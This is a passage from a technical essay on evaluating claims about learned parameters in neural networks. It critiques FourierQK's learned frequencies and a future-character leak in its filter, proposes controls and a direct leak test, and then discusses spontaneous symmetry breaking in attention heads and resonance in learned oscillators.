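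With the scaling corrected, all four frequencies ended closer to their starting values, and the third hardly moved. The periods became 56, 18, 8 and 5 characters. The "sub-paragraph" period shrank from 27 characters to 18 because Zeris fixed a constant in the attention formula (and perhaps changed other settings at the same time), which is hard to reconcile with the period being a property of English. Every seed shared the same starting values and training schedule, and those alone would make the runs agree, so agreement between seeds is not the strong evidence of linguistic structure that Zeris takes it to be. Zeris also cites agreement between the two versions of the code, but they agree less than Zeris suggests. The second frequency was twice the first in July and more than three times the first after the correction.

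Zeris also checks the learned periods with empirical mode decomposition, which splits a signal into oscillations without choosing their frequencies in advance. In the trained network's queries and keys, it found oscillations within about 5% of each learned period. However, the network had trained with filters at those same frequencies, so the filters could have produced the match. The method also tends to split even pure noise into oscillations whose periods roughly double from one to the next. A better comparison would repeat the analysis on networks that started from other frequencies.

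### A limit that guarantees its own value

An earlier experiment, in *Beyond Sinusoids* (Zeris, 2026), shows how a set-up can produce a suspiciously exact number. A transformer was given 128 waves for encoding positions, each with a learnable frequency $\omega$ and width $\sigma$. To keep every wave a proper wavelet, the code raised $\omega$ to $5/\sigma$ whenever it fell below that value. All 128 products $\omega\sigma$ started at 5 and were still 5, to six decimal places, after training.

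The limit makes this result nearly inevitable, though Zeris calls it the most striking finding and suggests that it may reflect a reproducible property of character-level language. Once $\omega$ is below $5/\sigma$, the network uses $5/\sigma$ instead, so the product is 5 by arithmetic. Small changes to $\omega$ then have no effect on the output, so $\omega$ has no gradient and can't rise back above the limit by itself. A separate experiment also ended at 5.000, but it had the same starting value and the same limit. To its credit, Zeris discusses all of this at some length, warns that the optimiser may be exploiting the limit and that the two experiments may agree because they share code, and proposes a rerun without the limit.

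The widths of these waves are also a warning about linguistic labels. Zeris (2026), in *Energy-Gated Attention and Wavelet Positional Encoding*, reported learned widths in four clusters, from 2 to 100 characters, and matched them to characters, words, clauses and sentences. *Beyond Sinusoids* describes the same kind of model, trained on the same text to the same final loss, but there every width lies between 1.5 and 4.5 characters, which the paper explains as the scale of characters and short words. Both sets of numbers received a plausible linguistic interpretation. (Zeris had called the four clusters only suggestive.)

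### How later characters leak through the filter

During training, a network like this receives a whole passage at once and has to predict the next character at every position. A rule called the causal mask stops the attention layer from passing information from later positions to earlier ones. FourierQK applies the mask after the filter, and by then the filter has already mixed the positions together. Filtering by frequency amounts to replacing each query with a weighted sum of the queries around it, where the weight at a distance of $\tau$ positions is proportional to

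$$\kappa(\tau)= e^{-\frac12(2\pi\sigma\tau/256)^2}\cos(2\pi f\tau/256)$$

This is the same for $\tau$ and $-\tau$, so later positions count as much as earlier ones. With $f=4$ and $\sigma=2$, the next character gets 99% of the weight of the current one. Each query therefore contains the character the network is supposed to predict, blended with a few dozen neighbours on either side.

The mask still lets only earlier positions pass on their contents, but the scores determine which of them do, and those scores now depend on later text. If the next character is an "e", the blended query can give a high score to earlier positions that hold an "e", and the network can copy from them.

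On this account, a wider filter should work better because it blends each character with fewer neighbours. The follow-up results fit this prediction well. The middle column gives the distance over which the filter spreads each character (one standard deviation).

| Filter width $\sigma$ (bins) | Spread (characters) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81 | 0.840 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.326 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 0.023 |

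A loss of 0.023 means the model typically gives the correct next character in unseen Shakespeare a probability of 98%, which isn't believable unless it has access to the answer. Zeris agrees that the widest filter leaks and that filters leak more when they let through a larger share of frequencies, but calls the two narrower filters "clean".

When Zeris restricted the filters to earlier characters, the gain disappeared. Three such causal filters had losses between 1.512 and 1.540, slightly worse than standard attention. Zeris attributes this to reach, because the causal filters covered only 128 positions, whereas the Fourier filter mixes all 256. But the weights of the successful filter with $\sigma=2$ fall to about 1% of their peak within 60 positions. A causal filter with 128 positions has room for practically all of that filter's backward half and is missing mainly the forward half, so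 lack of reach is a poor explanation.

### Why shuffled text can't rule out a leak

Zeris's case that the narrower filters are clean depends on a test that subtracts the loss on ordinary text from the loss on text with its characters in random order. Zeris treats a gap above 4 as a sign that the network uses the order of the text, and a gap below 2 as a sign of a leak.

If shuffling the characters raises the loss only slightly, that is strong evidence of a leak. After the scaling correction, the network with four frequencies had a loss of 0.019 on ordinary text, and shuffling raised it by only 0.38. Even on shuffled text, the network typically gave the correct character a probability of 67%, which is impossible without access to that character. Zeris accepts that a leak dominates this result but keeps the July version with four frequencies as the main result, arguing that the scaling error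 had limited the leak, though that would not have removed it.

A large gap shows much less, because a network may be able to use leaked characters only in real English. The filter blends characters together, and separating them again may depend on knowing which letters tend to occur together. Shuffling would remove those patterns. For example, a network might recover every answer from ordinary text, with a loss of zero, but only guess evenly among the 65 possible characters when the text is shuffled. Guessing evenly has a loss of $\ln 65$, or 4.17, so this network would have a gap of 4.17 and appear not to use leaked characters. Zeris reports the same gap for the filter with $\sigma=2$.

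A network with no leak can also fail the threshold test, because the gap depends partly on how confident the network is when it is wrong. If a network with a loss of 1.47 on ordinary text assigned equal probability to every possible next token on shuffled text, its gap would be only 2.7. The standard network's gap is 5.8 because it keeps making confident predictions on shuffled text as if it were English.

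There is a direct test that takes seconds and needs no threshold:

1. Turn off any randomness in the network, run a passage through it and record the outputs at positions 1 to 100.
2. Change the character at position 101 and run the passage again.
3. Compare the outputs at positions 1 to 100. Any difference larger than rounding error is a leak.
4. Repeat with other passages, other cut-off points and characters further ahead.

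The test also works on an untrained network, so a researcher can run it before training. To measure how much a trained network relies on a leak, the researcher can replace everything after a given position with random characters and compute the loss at that position alone. A high loss would show that this network depends on later characters. To learn what the architecture can do without them, the researcher has to retrain it with a causal filter.

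### What the leak does to the other findings

In July, Zeris argued that FourierQK doesn't leak because its filter reduces each position to a single number dominated by one frequency, so the causal mask is enough. But that number still depends on every character in the passage. By October, Zeris had accepted that the network learns to exploit later characters. Zeris now recommends the method for models such as BERT, which fill gaps in a text and are meant to use the text on both sides. The reported losses don't support that use either, because BERT trains on text with the target words hidden, while FourierQK's inputs contained the characters it had to predict.

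Zeris also reports that an outside reviewer wrote separate code for the four-frequency network and got almost the same loss, 0.020. This is good evidence against a coding error, but every correct implementation will reproduce a leak in the method itself.

Zeris's claim that phase is essential should also be re-examined, because both tests of it used the filter that lets later characters through. Removing phase information raised the loss from 0.632 to 1.423 in one ablation, and random phases gave a loss of 2.017 against 0.608 in another comparison. The phases of the waves determine where their crests fall, so changing them also scrambles the information about where the later characters are. The loss would therefore also rise if the network had been using phase to locate leaked characters.

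Zeris recognised this and ran a further experiment with a causal network, disturbing the phases only after training. The loss rose from 1.498 to 3.159 with random phases, and to 4.097 with no phase information. A causal network can't see later characters, so they can't explain this result, and the trained network does depend on phase. But even with its phases intact, the network did slightly worse than standard attention, so there is no improvement to attribute to phase. An earlier attempt to feed phase into attention hadn't helped either, though Zeris treats that small, single-seed result as preliminary.

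The leak also makes it harder to tell where the learned frequencies came from. Training may well have moved the slowest one from bin 4 to bin 5.2. If so, it probably moved there because the filter was then most useful for recovering the next character, and that value may have little to do with the rhythms of English.

### Controls that separate these causes

Audio researchers faced a similar question several years ago. Many speech systems begin with a bank of filters, each passing a band of frequencies. When researchers made these filters learnable, the filters barely moved from their usual starting layout, the mel scale, which imitates human hearing. This alone did not show that the mel scale was already close to ideal.

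Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023), in *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*, tested the effect of the starting value by starting 40 filters from four layouts: two scales based on hearing (mel and bark), even spacing and random. They trained each layout on two tasks, detecting speech in noise and identifying 397 species of bird, once with learnable filters and once with frozen ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the filters in the speech task moved an average of 0.07 when they started evenly spaced and 0.23 when they started from the random layout. They moved more in the bird task, but only the random layout changed its overall shape, becoming more evenly spaced.

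Making the filters learnable improved almost every score, but the results still depended on the starting layout. For speech detection, the learned filters scored 0.862 from even spacing and 0.807 from the random layout (on F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms). Even spacing did better than the mel scale and the other layouts on both tasks. Anderson and colleagues point out that if the filters had reached the best solution, they would have performed about equally well from every start. An experiment that used only the mel scale would not have revealed these differences.

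Freezing parameters can also show that learned values are useful. Many language models encode position with RoPE, which rotates pairs of numbers in the queries and keys as the position advances, each pair at its own fixed speed. In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) made the 32 speeds learnable in models of 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters and exempted the speeds from weight decay. The exemption is important because the value that decay pulls a parameter towards depends on how the parameter is written. Decay pulls a frequency in FourierQK towards one cycle per passage, but in LeRoPE it would have pulled each speed back towards its starting value and understated the effect of training.

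The slow rotations became much slower, in a similar pattern for each of three seeds. These runs all started from the standard speeds, so their agreement doesn't rule out an influence from those speeds. Changing the length of the training texts gave stronger evidence. One rotation came to dominate the effect of position on attention, and its period was about 2.2 times the text length at 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. The starting speeds were the same at each length, so they can't explain why the period grew with the texts.

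Karypis and colleagues then froze the speeds learned in one run and trained a new network with them. The new network achieved 63.6% of the improvement that learned speeds gave over ordinary RoPE. Most of the benefit therefore came from the values, and the rest apparently came from learning them together with the other parameters. The improvement is consistent but small. Ordinary RoPE needs only 3.4% more computation to match the largest model with learned speeds.

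Learned values can have different origins within one network. *DeltaNet-PC* (2026) has 128 learnable rotation speeds. After training, 88 to 94 of them were below 0.001 radians per position, while the fastest 30 or so stayed near their starting values. With the standard spacing, about 31 would have started below 0.001. Training therefore moved roughly 60 below that threshold, so a claim that the task determined the speeds would be true of about half of them.

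For FourierQK, the first step would be a causal filter that passes the direct test for leaks, since we can learn little about language from frequencies trained with a leak. Zeris could then exempt the frequency from decay and start it from bins 1, 4, 16 and 64, with several seeds for each. The learning rate would also need to be higher, because at the July settings a frequency that starts at bin 64 can't get anywhere near bin 4. The most useful addition would be a set of networks with the frequency frozen at different bins, to show which frequency gives the lowest loss without relying on gradient descent to find it. A clear minimum near bin 4, with runs from other starts ending there, would be good evidence that the task favours a period of about 64 characters. If the loss were much the same at every bin, we could infer almost nothing about the text from the learned frequency, wherever it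 ended up.

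## When is an asymmetry among learned parameters spontaneous symmetry breaking?

The invented researcher with eight wave heads found a mean phase of 0.2 radians and called it "spontaneous symmetry breaking". Like the claims about FourierQK's frequencies, this is a claim about origin, but a more specific one. It means that the set-up favoured neither positive nor negative phases, and each run ended up on one side anyway. If so, a fair share of new runs should end up on the other side, which the researcher can check.

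### What has to be symmetric

A symmetry of a training problem is a change to the parameters that leaves the problem unchanged. For phases, the obvious candidate is a mirror that replaces every $\varphi$ with $-\varphi$. This is a symmetry only if the loss stays the same, the initialisation produces $\varphi$ and $-\varphi$ equally often, and the optimiser takes a run with mirrored starting values along the mirrored path. Sometimes the mirror also has to act on the data. For example, if playing a signal backwards changes the best phase from $\varphi$ to $-\varphi$, the data must contain backward signals as often as forward ones.

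When all of this holds, every run that ends at $\varphi$ has an equally likely counterpart that ends at $-\varphi$, so the average over all possible runs is exactly zero, however lopsided each run is. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) proves a similar result for predictions. If very wide networks train on every transformed copy of each example, their average prediction respects the symmetry at every stage of training, even though the individual networks' predictions don't. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) also limits its claims to the true mean over all starting values and random choices. It leaves to later work the error from averaging a finite number of networks, which is large with three seeds.

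Symmetry breaking is explicit if the data, architecture, initialisation or optimiser already favours one side, and spontaneous if none of them does and the side varies from run to run. An order parameter is a quantity that is zero in the symmetric state and non-zero once the symmetry is broken. For a single phase $\varphi$, $|\varphi|$ at the end of a run can serve as the order parameter, but the mean of $\varphi$ over seeds cannot, because it stays at zero when the breaking is spontaneous.

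Strictly, the physical definition applies only to infinitely large systems, because random fluctuations eventually move a finite system from one asymmetric state to another. *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models* argues that the term still fits a finite network, even one trained without randomness after initialisation. This seems reasonable, since training usually stops long before a run would switch states.

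### A loss with two valleys

The simplest example has one phase and the loss

$$L(\varphi) = (\varphi^2-\varphi_0^2)^2$$

This loss is zero at $\varphi_0$ and $-\varphi_0$, with a hump of height $\varphi_0^4$ between them. Its slope is $4\varphi(\varphi^2-\varphi_0^2)$. A phase that starts slightly above zero therefore increases, speeding up at first, and settles at $\varphi_0$, while one that starts slightly below zero settles at $-\varphi_0$. If the starting values are symmetric around zero, half the runs end at each value.

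The mean over $n$ seeds is then typically about $\varphi_0/\sqrt{n}$ away from zero. With three seeds, the mean can't be zero. All three values have the same sign a quarter of the time, which gives a mean of $\pm\varphi_0$, and otherwise they split two to one, which gives $\pm\varphi_0/3$.

Now add a small tilt:

$$L(\varphi) = (\varphi^2-\varphi_0^2)^2 + h\varphi$$

A positive $h$ makes the negative valley deeper and shifts both valleys slightly in the negative direction, by about $h/8\varphi_0^2$. It also shifts the top of the hump in the positive direction, to about $h/4\varphi_0^2$. This second shift matters much more, because every run that starts below that value ends in the negative valley.

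For example, let $\varphi_0 = 1$ and $h = 0.1$. The negative valley is only about 0.2 deeper than the positive one, while the hump has height 1 and its top is at 0.025. The results depend heavily on the spread of the starting phases around zero (the first column gives their standard deviation).

| Spread of starting phases | Tilt $h$ | Runs ending negative | Mean over many seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
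| 0.05 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 69% | −0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 99% | −1.00 |

Starting the phases very close to zero makes the outcome more sensitive to a slight bias, even though it looks neutral. Once $h$ exceeds about $1.54\,\varphi_0^3$, the positive valley disappears and every run ends negative, wherever it starts.

An off-centre initialisation can have the same effect even when the loss is symmetric. If the starting phases average 0.02 with a spread of 0.01, about 98% of runs end in the positive valley.

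*Finite-size scaling of hetero-associative retrieval in continuous-signal-driven Ising spin systems* (2026) reports similar behavior in a simulated network of magnetic spins. The network stores patterns and has to settle on one of them when it receives a blend of two. With an equal blend, 58.9% of 500 seeds settled on a single pattern, split evenly between the two, and many of the others stayed in the blend. When one pattern had at least twice the weight of the other, the network settled on it every time.

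### The eight heads again

A mean phase with the same sign in every seed is therefore evidence *against* spontaneous breaking, and the evidence is stronger with more seeds. In a symmetric set-up, all $n$ runs agree in sign with probability $2^{1-n}$, which is 25% for three seeds, 3% for six and 0.2% for ten.

The invented researcher pooled all 24 phases, so the mean of 0.2 could have come from three runs with mean phases of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, or from runs with 0.6, 0.6 and −0.6. Two valleys at ±0.6 would most likely produce a two-to-one split like the second set. The first set looks like a bias, though three runs can easily agree by chance.

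A more basic problem with the claim is that this network has no mirror symmetry to break. It predicts the next value of a signal, so its heads attend only to earlier positions, and phases of 0.2 and −0.2 aren't interchangeable. A consistently positive phase might be a real discovery about the signal, but it would be explicit symmetry breaking, not spontaneous.

The researcher could build a network in which the claim makes sense. Suppose the network fills in a missing value in the middle of a signal, and the kernels $e^{-\alpha|t|}\cos(\omega t+\varphi)$ extend equally far in both directions. If the training data contain every signal both forwards and backwards, and the rest of the network treats the two directions alike, then changing $\varphi$ to $-\varphi$ is a true symmetry. Training might still not break it, because a kernel with a phase of zero is its own mirror image and may well do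 best.

By contrast, a network can learn either of two equivalent descriptions of a wave, such as $(\omega,\varphi)$ and $(-\omega,-\varphi)$, without breaking any symmetry that affects its behaviour.

### Does the optimiser respect the symmetry?

For symmetry breaking to be spontaneous, the optimiser must preserve the symmetry as well as the loss. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical recent size of that parameter's own gradient. If the loss has a sign-flip symmetry, flipping a parameter's sign reverses its gradient and its step without changing the size of either, so Adam preserves the symmetry.

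Most rotations of the parameter axes change the direction in which Adam moves. Suppose two parameters have the gradient (2, 1). Ignoring the overall minus sign, ordinary gradient descent moves along (2, 1), while Adam's first step is along (1, 1), because it gives both parameters the same step size. If we turn the axes by 45°, the gradient becomes (0.71, 2.12). Adam again steps along (1, 1), but in the old axes that is (1.41, 0). The loss is the same, but Adam's direction has changed by 45°, whereas gradient descent would move in the same direction both times.

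*Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that rotating the parameter axes affects Adam but not stochastic gradient descent, and that reordering the parameters does not affect Adam. *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) proves that reorderings and sign flips, alone or combined, are the only such changes of axes that do not affect Adam.

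Whether this affects learned phases depends on how the code parameterizes the wave. If $\varphi$ is a parameter, Adam treats all phases alike, although weight decay would pull them towards zero, which preserves the mirror symmetry but still favours one phase. Many programs instead write the wave as $a\cos\omega t + b\sin\omega t$ and learn $a$ and $b$, so shifting the phase rotates the pair $(a, b)$. If both start almost at zero, Adam's first step makes them nearly equal in size, and the phase begins close to 45°, 135°, 225° or 315°. Heads could cluster at those four angles for reasons unrelated to the task.

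Other algorithms can break symmetries too, by exerting an effective force on the parameters that does not come from the loss. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) derives a condition under which this force breaks a continuous symmetry, one that allows changes of any size, as rotations do. By that condition, the force leaves rotation symmetries intact but generally breaks rescaling symmetries, such as doubling a wave's amplitude and halving the weight that multiplies it afterwards.

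A researcher can test directly whether an optimiser respects a symmetry. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of small transformers on modular addition, using the same data in the same order. In one network of each pair, Singh applied the same rotation to an attention head's queries and keys. This doesn't change the head's scores, so the two networks computed exactly the same function at the start. For comparison, Singh made other pairs that differed only by a tiny perturbation, to show how far rounding errors alone would drive two networks apart.

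With Adam, the rotated pairs separated about ten thousand times as much as the perturbed pairs at the first step. By the end of training, the matrices that determine the heads' scores differed by 56%. With stochastic gradient descent, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the perturbed ones. The comparison with perturbed pairs is necessary because, with a third optimiser, Muon, both kinds of pair drifted apart late in training. Singh attributes this drift to numerical error.

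### Mirroring a run

The same method works for phases. You can train one network normally and a second with every starting phase negated, every signal reversed in time and all other random choices unchanged. If the set-up is symmetric, the second network's phases should be the negatives of the first's, apart from rounding error.

The sizes have to match as well as the signs. In the tilted example with $h = 0.1$, runs that start at 0.1 and −0.1 end on opposite sides of zero, but at 0.987 and −1.012, so a researcher who looked only at the signs would miss the tilt.

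When the test fails, the architecture, the optimiser or a bug in the code is treating the two directions differently. Mirroring the starting phases and the data separately shows which one determines the sign. If reversing only the starting phases reverses the final ones, the initialisation determines it. If reversing only the data does so, the data determines it, and the symmetry breaking is explicit.

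A symmetric rule can still generate biased training data, because a finite sample leans slightly one way by chance. If every seed uses the same training file, every run has the same bias, and the runs may develop the same asymmetry for that reason alone. Generating new data for each seed or including the mirror image of every example removes this shared bias.

### Two clusters and a threshold

Across a few dozen seeds, spontaneous breaking should produce two clusters of final phases, at equal distances on either side of zero and with about the same number of seeds in each. Plain noise produces a single cluster around zero. The average of $\varphi^4$ divided by the square of the average of $\varphi^2$ helps tell the two apart. This ratio is 3 for normally distributed noise around zero and 1 for two tight clusters at $\pm\varphi_0$. A single tight cluster away from zero also gives 1, so the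 researcher has to check that both signs occur.

It is more convincing still to predict when the symmetry will break and then vary the set-up to see whether it does. The double well is a special case of

$$L(\varphi) = \varphi^4 + r\varphi^2$$

plus a constant, with $r=-2\varphi_0^2$. While $r$ is positive, the only valley is at zero. As $r$ falls below zero, two valleys appear at $\pm\sqrt{-r/2}$ and move apart. At $r = -0.08$ they are at ±0.2. An explicit bias blurs this threshold. With a tilt of $h = 0.001$, the phase is already at about −0.06 when $r$ reaches zero, and it has the same sign in every run.

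Iqbal, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous symmetry breaking and Goldstone modes for deep information propagation*, tested a predicted threshold of this kind. Their networks pass complex numbers through up to 100 layers. Rotating the phase of every input to these layers by the same angle rotates the phase of every output by that angle. The order parameter is the average squared size of the numbers in the deep layers. The theory predicts that signals die out if the scale of the random starting weights is below 1 and keep a finite size if it is above 1. Measurements on untrained networks closely followed the predicted curve, and 100-layer networks trained to classify pictures of clothing began to learn at about the same threshold.

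This symmetry breaking is in the signals rather than the learned parameters, and it exists before training starts. The input also determines which phase emerges, so a repeated direction wouldn't indicate a hidden bias here. Iqbal and colleagues warn that their order parameter differs from the usual one in physics, which measures whether the parts of a system align.

### A theory that predicts where the symmetry breaks

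A network may break a symmetry because it is too small to preserve it. Chlon and Chlon (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity*, work out when this should happen in an attention head. A head's score for a pair of tokens is a sum of $k$ products, where $k$ is the head dimension.

Suppose each token is a direction in three-dimensional space, and the correct score depends only on the angle between two directions, so rotating both together doesn't change it. The simplest such score is the cosine of the angle, $x_1y_1+x_2y_2+x_3y_3$, which needs three products. A head with only two products must leave out one axis. Every axis is an equally good choice, so the best heads form a family related by rotations, and none of them is symmetric under all rotations.

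More detailed scores need further blocks of products, of sizes 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. A symmetric head has to use all of a block or none of it. In Chlon and Chlon's task the smaller blocks matter more, so the best head is symmetric only when $k$ is a running total of the block sizes, such as 1, 4, 9 or 16. At $k = 6$, a symmetric head would use the first two blocks and leave two dimensions unused. An asymmetric head can use those two dimensions for part of the third block and reach a lower loss.

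The order parameter is rotation sensitivity, the mean squared change in the score when a random rotation acts on both tokens. If the best head uses $r$ of the $d$ dimensions in a block of strength $\lambda$, the theory predicts a sensitivity of

$$2\lambda^2 r\left(1-\frac{r}{d}\right)$$

For $k = 6$, with $\lambda = 0.6$, $r = 2$ and $d = 5$, this gives 0.86.

Chlon and Chlon wrote their predictions to a file before training heads of every dimension from 1 to 20, with three seeds each. When the heads were trained to match the correct scores by squared error, their sensitivity was between 0.002 and 0.007 at dimensions 1, 4, 9 and 16, and between 0.20 and 0.87 at all other dimensions. It typically differed from the formula by 0.004. Correct predictions of both where a symmetry breaks and by how much, at 20 settings, are far better evidence than an asymmetry noticed afterwards.

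Real attention heads use softmax, which ignores any constant added to all the scores. A head therefore doesn't need to represent the first block, and the predicted symmetric dimensions become 3, 8 and 15. This prediction partly failed for heads with peaked attention, which concentrates on fewer tokens. They were symmetric at 3 and nearly so at 15, but clearly asymmetric at 8, where their error of 0.208 was lower than the best symmetric head's 0.259.

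After this failure, Chlon and Chlon recorded a new hypothesis, that flatter attention would restore the symmetric head. It did. After rescaling to allow for the flatter scores, the sensitivity was 0.0024 at dimension 8 and at least 0.78 at the neighbouring dimensions they tested. Their explanation is that under peaked attention the benefit of using one dimension depends on which others the head already uses, so the best head no longer fills the blocks in order.

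At dimension 10 with peaked attention, the trained heads were asymmetric and performed worse than the best symmetric head (0.150 against 0.138), so a lack of capacity can't explain the asymmetry. When Chlon and Chlon started a simplified version of the head near the symmetric solution, it stayed there, but training from random weights didn't reach that solution. An asymmetry can therefore result from a failure of training, even in a task where limited capacity makes other heads asymmetric.

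It remains unclear how arbitrary these heads' directions are. With two dimensions and squared error, the three seeds produced rather similar axes, with an average cosine of 0.85, ignoring sign, whereas random axes would average 0.5. With three dimensions the average was only 0.19. Chlon and Chlon say that three seeds are too few to settle this and point out that they used Adam, whose updates depend on the choice of coordinate axes. In their guide to interpreting such results, they advise suspecting the data, architecture or optimiser when runs agree on a direction.

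### Breaking a symmetry on purpose

In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) deliberately broke the rotation symmetry of queries and keys. They added random numbers with an average of 0.5 to every query, drawing new numbers for each training batch, and treated the values (the contents that a head passes on) similarly. Training couldn't adjust these additions, so every head in every run had the same preferred direction.

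The networks learned to use it. For each head, Silverstein and colleagues found the 15 tokens whose keys were most closely aligned with the preferred direction. The average cosine was 0.73 in networks trained with their main optimiser, compared with 0.49 in networks without the additions. They calculated that the best match among some 50,000 randomly oriented keys would be about 0.58, and 97% of the heads exceeded that. Someone who analysed the trained networks without knowing about the additions would find a striking alignment in nearly every head and every seed. That alignment would be real and learned, but in a direction the programmers chose.

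The effect on the loss differed between optimisers. These are the best results from two seeds each, for language models with 124 million parameters.

| Optimiser | Loss with symmetry | Loss with additions |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Conserving Descent | 3.93 | 3.35 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 |

Energy Conserving Descent imitates motion without friction, and Silverstein and colleagues argue that the symmetry makes it waste speed on rotations that don't affect the output. The three optimisers that improved respect the symmetry at least approximately, and AdamW, a common form of Adam, doesn't. This fits the theory, but two seeds are weak evidence for the smaller differences. The gain also depended on the rest of the network, as Energy Conserving Descent improved by only 0.03 with a more common activation function.

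In further experiments, Silverstein and colleagues let training adjust the additions. That restores the symmetry, because the preferred direction can then rotate along with the queries and keys. So a single setting in the code can determine whether a direction is built in or chosen during training.

### Heads that differ without doing different jobs

Swapping two heads, together with the weights applied to their outputs, doesn't change what an ordinary transformer computes, so researchers often describe differences between heads as broken symmetry. But a difference alone shows only that the heads didn't start out identical, because random initialisation makes them differ before the first training step. Even differences that training produces may have no function.

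*Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) demonstrates this in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each input is a sequence of random noise tokens, one of which also contains a signal, and the network has to pick out that token. The signal has a constant part and a part whose sign flips randomly from sequence to sequence. One attention pattern is enough to detect the constant part, but the network needs two heads to exploit the flipping part, one for each sign.

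Catteau and colleagues track two kinds of order parameter. One measures how much each head's weights align with each part of the signal. The other is half the squared distance between the two heads' weights, suitably scaled. Together they distinguish three phases, in the sense that ice and water are phases.

| Phase | Do the heads differ? | Alignment with the flipping part |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | No | None |
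| Symmetry broken, unspecialised | Yes | None |
| Specialised | Yes | Opposite in the two heads |

In the unspecialised phase with broken symmetry, the heads have fitted different chance patterns in the training sample. Both detect the constant part equally well, and neither detects the flipping part. This phase occurs when regularisation, the penalty on large weights, is weak and the amount of data is intermediate. Someone who compared only the heads' weights would see broken symmetry and might wrongly report that the heads had specialised.

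The control variable is the number of training sequences divided by the number of dimensions in each token. The theory predicts the values at which the phase changes, and simulations with ten seeds agreed closely. Catteau and colleagues took two precautions worth copying. They removed any accidental alignment with the signal from the starting weights and gave each seed new data as well as new weights. They also put equivalent solutions into a consistent order before averaging over seeds, because opposite alignments would otherwise have cancelled out.

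The theory relies on a standard method from statistical physics, but Catteau and colleagues haven't proved that the method's key assumption holds for this model. They also trained small BERT language models on 1,000 to 60,000 text sequences, with five seeds each. Heads that track grammatical relations appeared quite abruptly as the amount of text grew. Catteau and colleagues see this as strong support for a phase transition but acknowledge that experiments on finite networks can't strictly establish one.

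*Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models* more directly measures what heads do. Rosner, Gross, Koresh and Kanter silenced all but one of the twelve heads in the last layer of a BERT model. On average, the remaining head correctly predicted about 3,500 different tokens at least once, compared with about 23,000 for all twelve together. They call this spontaneous symmetry breaking because nothing in the training procedure assigns particular tokens to particular heads.

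Training clearly had an effect, since on a related classification task a randomly initialised network used only about two of the 64 possible labels, while 64 outputs of the trained network could recognise about 62. But it is doubtful that the head is the unit that specialises, because 64 outputs picked at random from all twelve heads gave almost the same results as the 64 outputs of one head. The narrow focus of a single output also has a largely arithmetical explanation, which is that the final layer can choose among only a handful of labels when its input is a single number. Rosner and colleagues calculated a similar limit for an untrained network.

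Showing that the heads divide the work requires finding that a head's own outputs handle some group of tokens better than a random selection of outputs does. Showing that the division is spontaneous also requires training with new seeds and finding that the same group goes to a different head.

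## When does a learned frequency show resonance?

In physics, an oscillator resonates when it responds most strongly to a driving signal near its natural frequency. Evidence of resonance therefore has to show how the response changes with the driving frequency. Researchers sometimes call a learned frequency a "resonance" because it is close to a frequency in the data, but the similarity between the two frequencies isn't enough to show this.

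### The driven oscillator

The standard example is a weight on a spring. Someone pushes it back and forth while friction slows it down:

$$\ddot x + 2\gamma\dot x + \omega_0^2x = F\cos\omega t$$

Here $x$ is the weight's displacement (each dot means a rate of change), $\omega_0$ is its natural frequency, $\gamma$ is the damping, and $F$ and $\omega$ are the strength and frequency of the push. After a while, the weight oscillates at the frequency of the push, with amplitude $F|H(\omega)|$, where

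$$|H(\omega)| = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(\omega_0^2-\omega^2)^2+(2\gamma\omega)^2}}$$

Near $\omega_0$ the first term under the root is almost zero, so only friction limits the response. Goshen College's *Resonance* derives the main features of the curve. The peak is at $\sqrt{\omega_0^2-2\gamma^2}$, slightly below $\omega_0$. With light damping, the squared response falls to half its maximum about $\gamma$ to either side of the peak, so the curve is about $2\gamma$ wide. The weight lags behind the push by almost nothing when the push is slow, by 90° at $\omega_0$ and by nearly 180° when the push is fast.

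With $\omega_0=6$ and $\gamma=0.3$, the peak is at 5.985 and the width is 0.6:

| Driving frequency | Response, relative to $\omega=6$ | Phase lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.13 | 4° |
| 5.7 | 0.73 | 44° |
| 6.0 | 1.00 | 90° |
| 6.3 | 0.68 | 134° |
| 12.0 | 0.03 | 176° |

Heavier damping lowers and widens the peak. Once $\gamma$ exceeds about $0.71\,\omega_0$, the peak disappears and the response is greatest for a constant push, although the oscillator still swings back and forth after a kick if $\gamma$ is below $\omega_0$.

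### What a claim of resonance predicts

The same two numbers, $\omega_0$ and $\gamma$, determine several quantities that a researcher can measure separately. The damping sets both the width of the curve and how fast the oscillation decays after the driving stops. In the example, the amplitude should fall to 37% after about 3.3 units of time, or roughly three cycles. If the curve were narrow but the oscillation decayed within one cycle, this model would be wrong.

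*Resonance*, in The Feynman Lectures on Physics, illustrates the difference between drawing a resonance curve and testing one. The moon drives tides in the atmosphere at a single period, 12.42 hours. From the size and delay of these tides, one can calculate $\omega_0$ and $\gamma$ and draw the whole curve. *Resonance* calls this "very poor science", because a curve calculated from one measured point has to pass through that point. The 1883 eruption of Krakatoa allowed a test of the curve, because it set the atmosphere oscillating with a period of about 10½ hours, close to the 10 hours and 20 minutes the curve had implied.

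Plotting $|H(\omega)|$ from a trained network's $\omega_0$ and $\gamma$ does not test whether the network resonates. If the network's code contains the formula for $H$, an untrained network will produce an equally smooth curve.

### OsciFormer's two demonstrations

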